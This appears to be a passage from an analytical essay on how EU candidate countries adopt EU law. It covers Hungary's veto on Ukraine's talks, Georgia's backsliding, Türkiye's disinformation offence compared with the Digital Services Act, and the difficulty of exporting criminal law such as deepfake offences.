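Ukraine spent two years meeting conditions without getting the reward, the opening of negotiating clusters, because Hungary would not agree. All six clusters were still closed when EU leaders noted the Commission's view that three were ready to open, Interfax-Ukraine reported. The veto lasted until Hungary changed its government and the new prime minister, Péter Magyar, lifted it in early June 2026, according to Euronews (2026). The EU opened the first cluster on 15 June and another on 14 July.

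Hungary kept some of its leverage. It had long complained about schooling for Ukraine's Hungarian minority. Ukraine's parliament had to amend its education law before the EU could open two more clusters in October, h.ua reports. Hungary then dropped its objections to the last two clusters in November, as Euronews' *Hungary to drop veto on opening full EU talks with Ukraine* (2026) had predicted that morning. Moldova Suverană's *PAS IMPORTANT PENTRU PARCURSUL EUROPEAN AL R. MOLDOVA ȘI UCRAINEI* reports that the dispute had delayed Moldova too, although Hungary's quarrel was with Ukraine.

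Such a veto makes the reward less certain and adds conditions unrelated to the EU law in question. North Macedonia suffered most from this. It changed its name in 2019 to satisfy Greece, and the next year Bulgaria blocked the start of membership talks because of disputes over history and language. A Macedonian politician would now find it hard to argue for another difficult reform for the sake of membership.

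Yet Ukraine kept working on its rules while Hungary blocked its membership talks. The government committed to an AI statute two months before the veto ended. It had EU money and early guidance from the Commission, and the war left it no attractive alternative to the EU. The veto seems to have delayed the formal steps more than the drafting. We can't tell whether Ukraine would have kept working through another five years of the veto.

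The Commission has since tried to make the reward look closer with its roadmaps for the four frontrunners, but the roadmaps do not bind the member states.

### Georgia's reversal

In June 2023, while seeking EU candidate status, Georgia passed a data protection law modelled on the GDPR. It became a candidate that December. Eleven months later, after a disputed election, Prime Minister Irakli Kobakhidze announced that Georgia would not pursue accession talks before the end of 2028.

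The Commission's November 2026 assessment found that Georgia has not completed the nine steps that the EU attached to candidate status in 2023, according to The Messenger's *EU Says Georgia's Accession Process Remains 'De Facto Halted' Amid Democratic Backsliding* (2026). JAMnews' *European Commission* (2026) reports that the Commission also declined to issue new recommendations. The decision is understandable, but it leaves Georgian officials who still want to follow EU law with less guidance.

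The external incentives model explains fairly well why adopted rules may change little. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier observe that the EU has less influence the more a government relies on illiberal practices to stay in power. A ruling party that could lose power under free elections and independent courts may value staying in office more than EU membership, even if membership is guaranteed.

A reversal usually begins with changes to the institutions behind EU-inspired laws rather than repeal of the laws themselves. In Georgia, this began before the country was an EU candidate. At the end of 2021, parliament took only a few days to abolish the independent office that supervised data protection and investigated abuses by officials. It divided the work between two new bodies, and the head of the old office lost her job. Georgia's data protection law remained in force after the talks stopped.

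The EU can still put pressure on Georgia. It has suspended visa-free travel for holders of Georgian diplomatic and service passports, and the Commission has warned that ordinary travellers could lose it too. But a wider suspension would mostly punish people who had no part in the decision, many of whom want Georgia to join the EU. Foreign ministers plan to discuss in January how to support them. The Commission also says the process could resume if the government changed course. The 2014 association agreement remains in force.

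### Rules made without a vote

A candidate has no vote on the EU laws it must accept, including later changes such as those to the AI Act in 2026. Norway has had a permanent arrangement of this kind for three decades. A government-appointed commission concluded in 2012 that Norway had adopted about three quarters of EU law, which it considered a serious democratic problem. Rules that nobody debated at home may also have few defenders when they prove expensive.

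Defenders of this arrangement usually reply that the state agreed to it and can leave. The national parliament still votes on its own law, and a candidate gets a full vote on the day it joins. This argument is stronger for Montenegro, which may wait a few years, than for North Macedonia, which has been a candidate since 2005. Norway's experts can at least take part in the Commission's preparatory work, and giving candidates a similar role would require very little of the EU.

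The lack of a vote is a more serious problem for criminal law. Under Article 83 of the EU treaty, a member state can halt a draft directive that would affect fundamental aspects of its criminal justice system and refer it to the EU's leaders. If the leaders don't agree, the other member states can go ahead without that state. A candidate country can't halt a directive this way. Germany's constitutional court held in 2009 that decisions on criminal law are especially sensitive for a country's ability to govern itself, because they express its moral judgments and can deprive people of their liberty.

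### Türkiye's disinformation offence

A government may also cite European rules to justify something the EU never asked for. In October 2022, Türkiye's parliament added Article 217/A to the penal code, which makes spreading false information a crime. The ruling party defended the reform by citing European legislation on online content, including the Digital Services Act, which has little in common with the Turkish article.

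| | Article 217/A | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can be punished | Anyone who publicly spreads the information | Online intermediaries, such as platforms |
| What is forbidden | Spreading false information about security, public order or public health, solely to cause anxiety, fear or panic, in a way that could disturb public peace | Failing in duties such as handling complaints or assessing risks |
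| Whether false information is illegal | Yes, under these conditions | Only if another law makes it so |
| Penalty | One to three years in prison, increased by half if the person hides their identity | Administrative fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover |

The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to consider how disinformation spreads on their services, but it provides no grounds for states to imprison the people who post it. The first known conviction under the Turkish article came within months, in February 2023, when a court sentenced the journalist Sinan Aygül to ten months in prison over posts about an alleged sexual abuse case. He had withdrawn the posts and apologized.

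A looser version of the argument relies on what individual member states do. When Republika Srpska, one of Bosnia and Herzegovina's two entities, made defamation a crime again in 2023, its leaders pointed out that many EU countries punish it too. But no EU law requires those countries to do so.

The best defence is to ask which article of which EU act requires the offence. A table of concordance would list no EU provision next to Article 217/A. But outside criticism helps only if the government has something to lose. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, criticised the Turkish draft days before the vote, and parliament passed it anyway. Albania's government shelved a 2019 package that would have let a media authority fine news websites and order them to remove content. The Venice Commission had also objected to that package, and EU governments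 had made the issue part of Albania's path to accession talks. The difference fits the external incentives model, since Albania had a realistic prospect of membership and Türkiye did not.

### Why criminal law is harder to export

Weak courts undermine criminal law more than market rules. A Serbian company that sells recruitment software in Germany will follow the AI Act even if the Serbian regulator never investigates, because the company would otherwise lose its German customers. A man who posts a sexual deepfake of his former girlfriend faces no such commercial pressure. He will be deterred only if he thinks the police may act, and his victim depends entirely on the local police and courts.

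Criminal cases also need more proof. A regulator can often correct a company's behaviour with a letter, while a prosecutor has to show who posted an image and what they intended. The World Bank's scores for the Western Balkans and Türkiye are consistent with this. Between 2003 and 2016 the region made larger and more lasting gains in the quality of regulation and administration than in democracy and the rule of law.

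Criminal law reforms are also easier to reverse than product rules, and more harmful when misused. When a government turns away from the EU, exporters have a reason to defend product rules, but few organised interests defend an independent prosecutor. Companies lose money when a product rule is copied badly, but a journalist can go to prison over a badly copied speech offence.

In 2026, however, Hungary's veto delayed market rules longer than criminal law. The cluster that contains most criminal law opened in June, four months before the one that contains the AI Act.

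Even a country about to join the EU can resist its rules on criminal law. Three days before its accession in 2013, Croatia changed its law on the European arrest warrant so that it would not have to surrender suspects for crimes committed before August 2002. The change protected a former intelligence chief whom Germany wanted over a 1983 murder. Croatia gave way only after the Commission threatened sanctions.

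An offence of publishing sexual deepfakes should be easier to enforce, because it does not threaten anyone's hold on power. A government that wants to enforce it mainly needs police time and officers who can get account data from foreign platforms and who take victims seriously. Training and equipment from abroad can help with the account data, and the EU and the Council of Europe already run joint cybercrime projects in the Western Balkans, Türkiye and the eastern neighbourhood. Changing how officers treat women who report these images may take longer.
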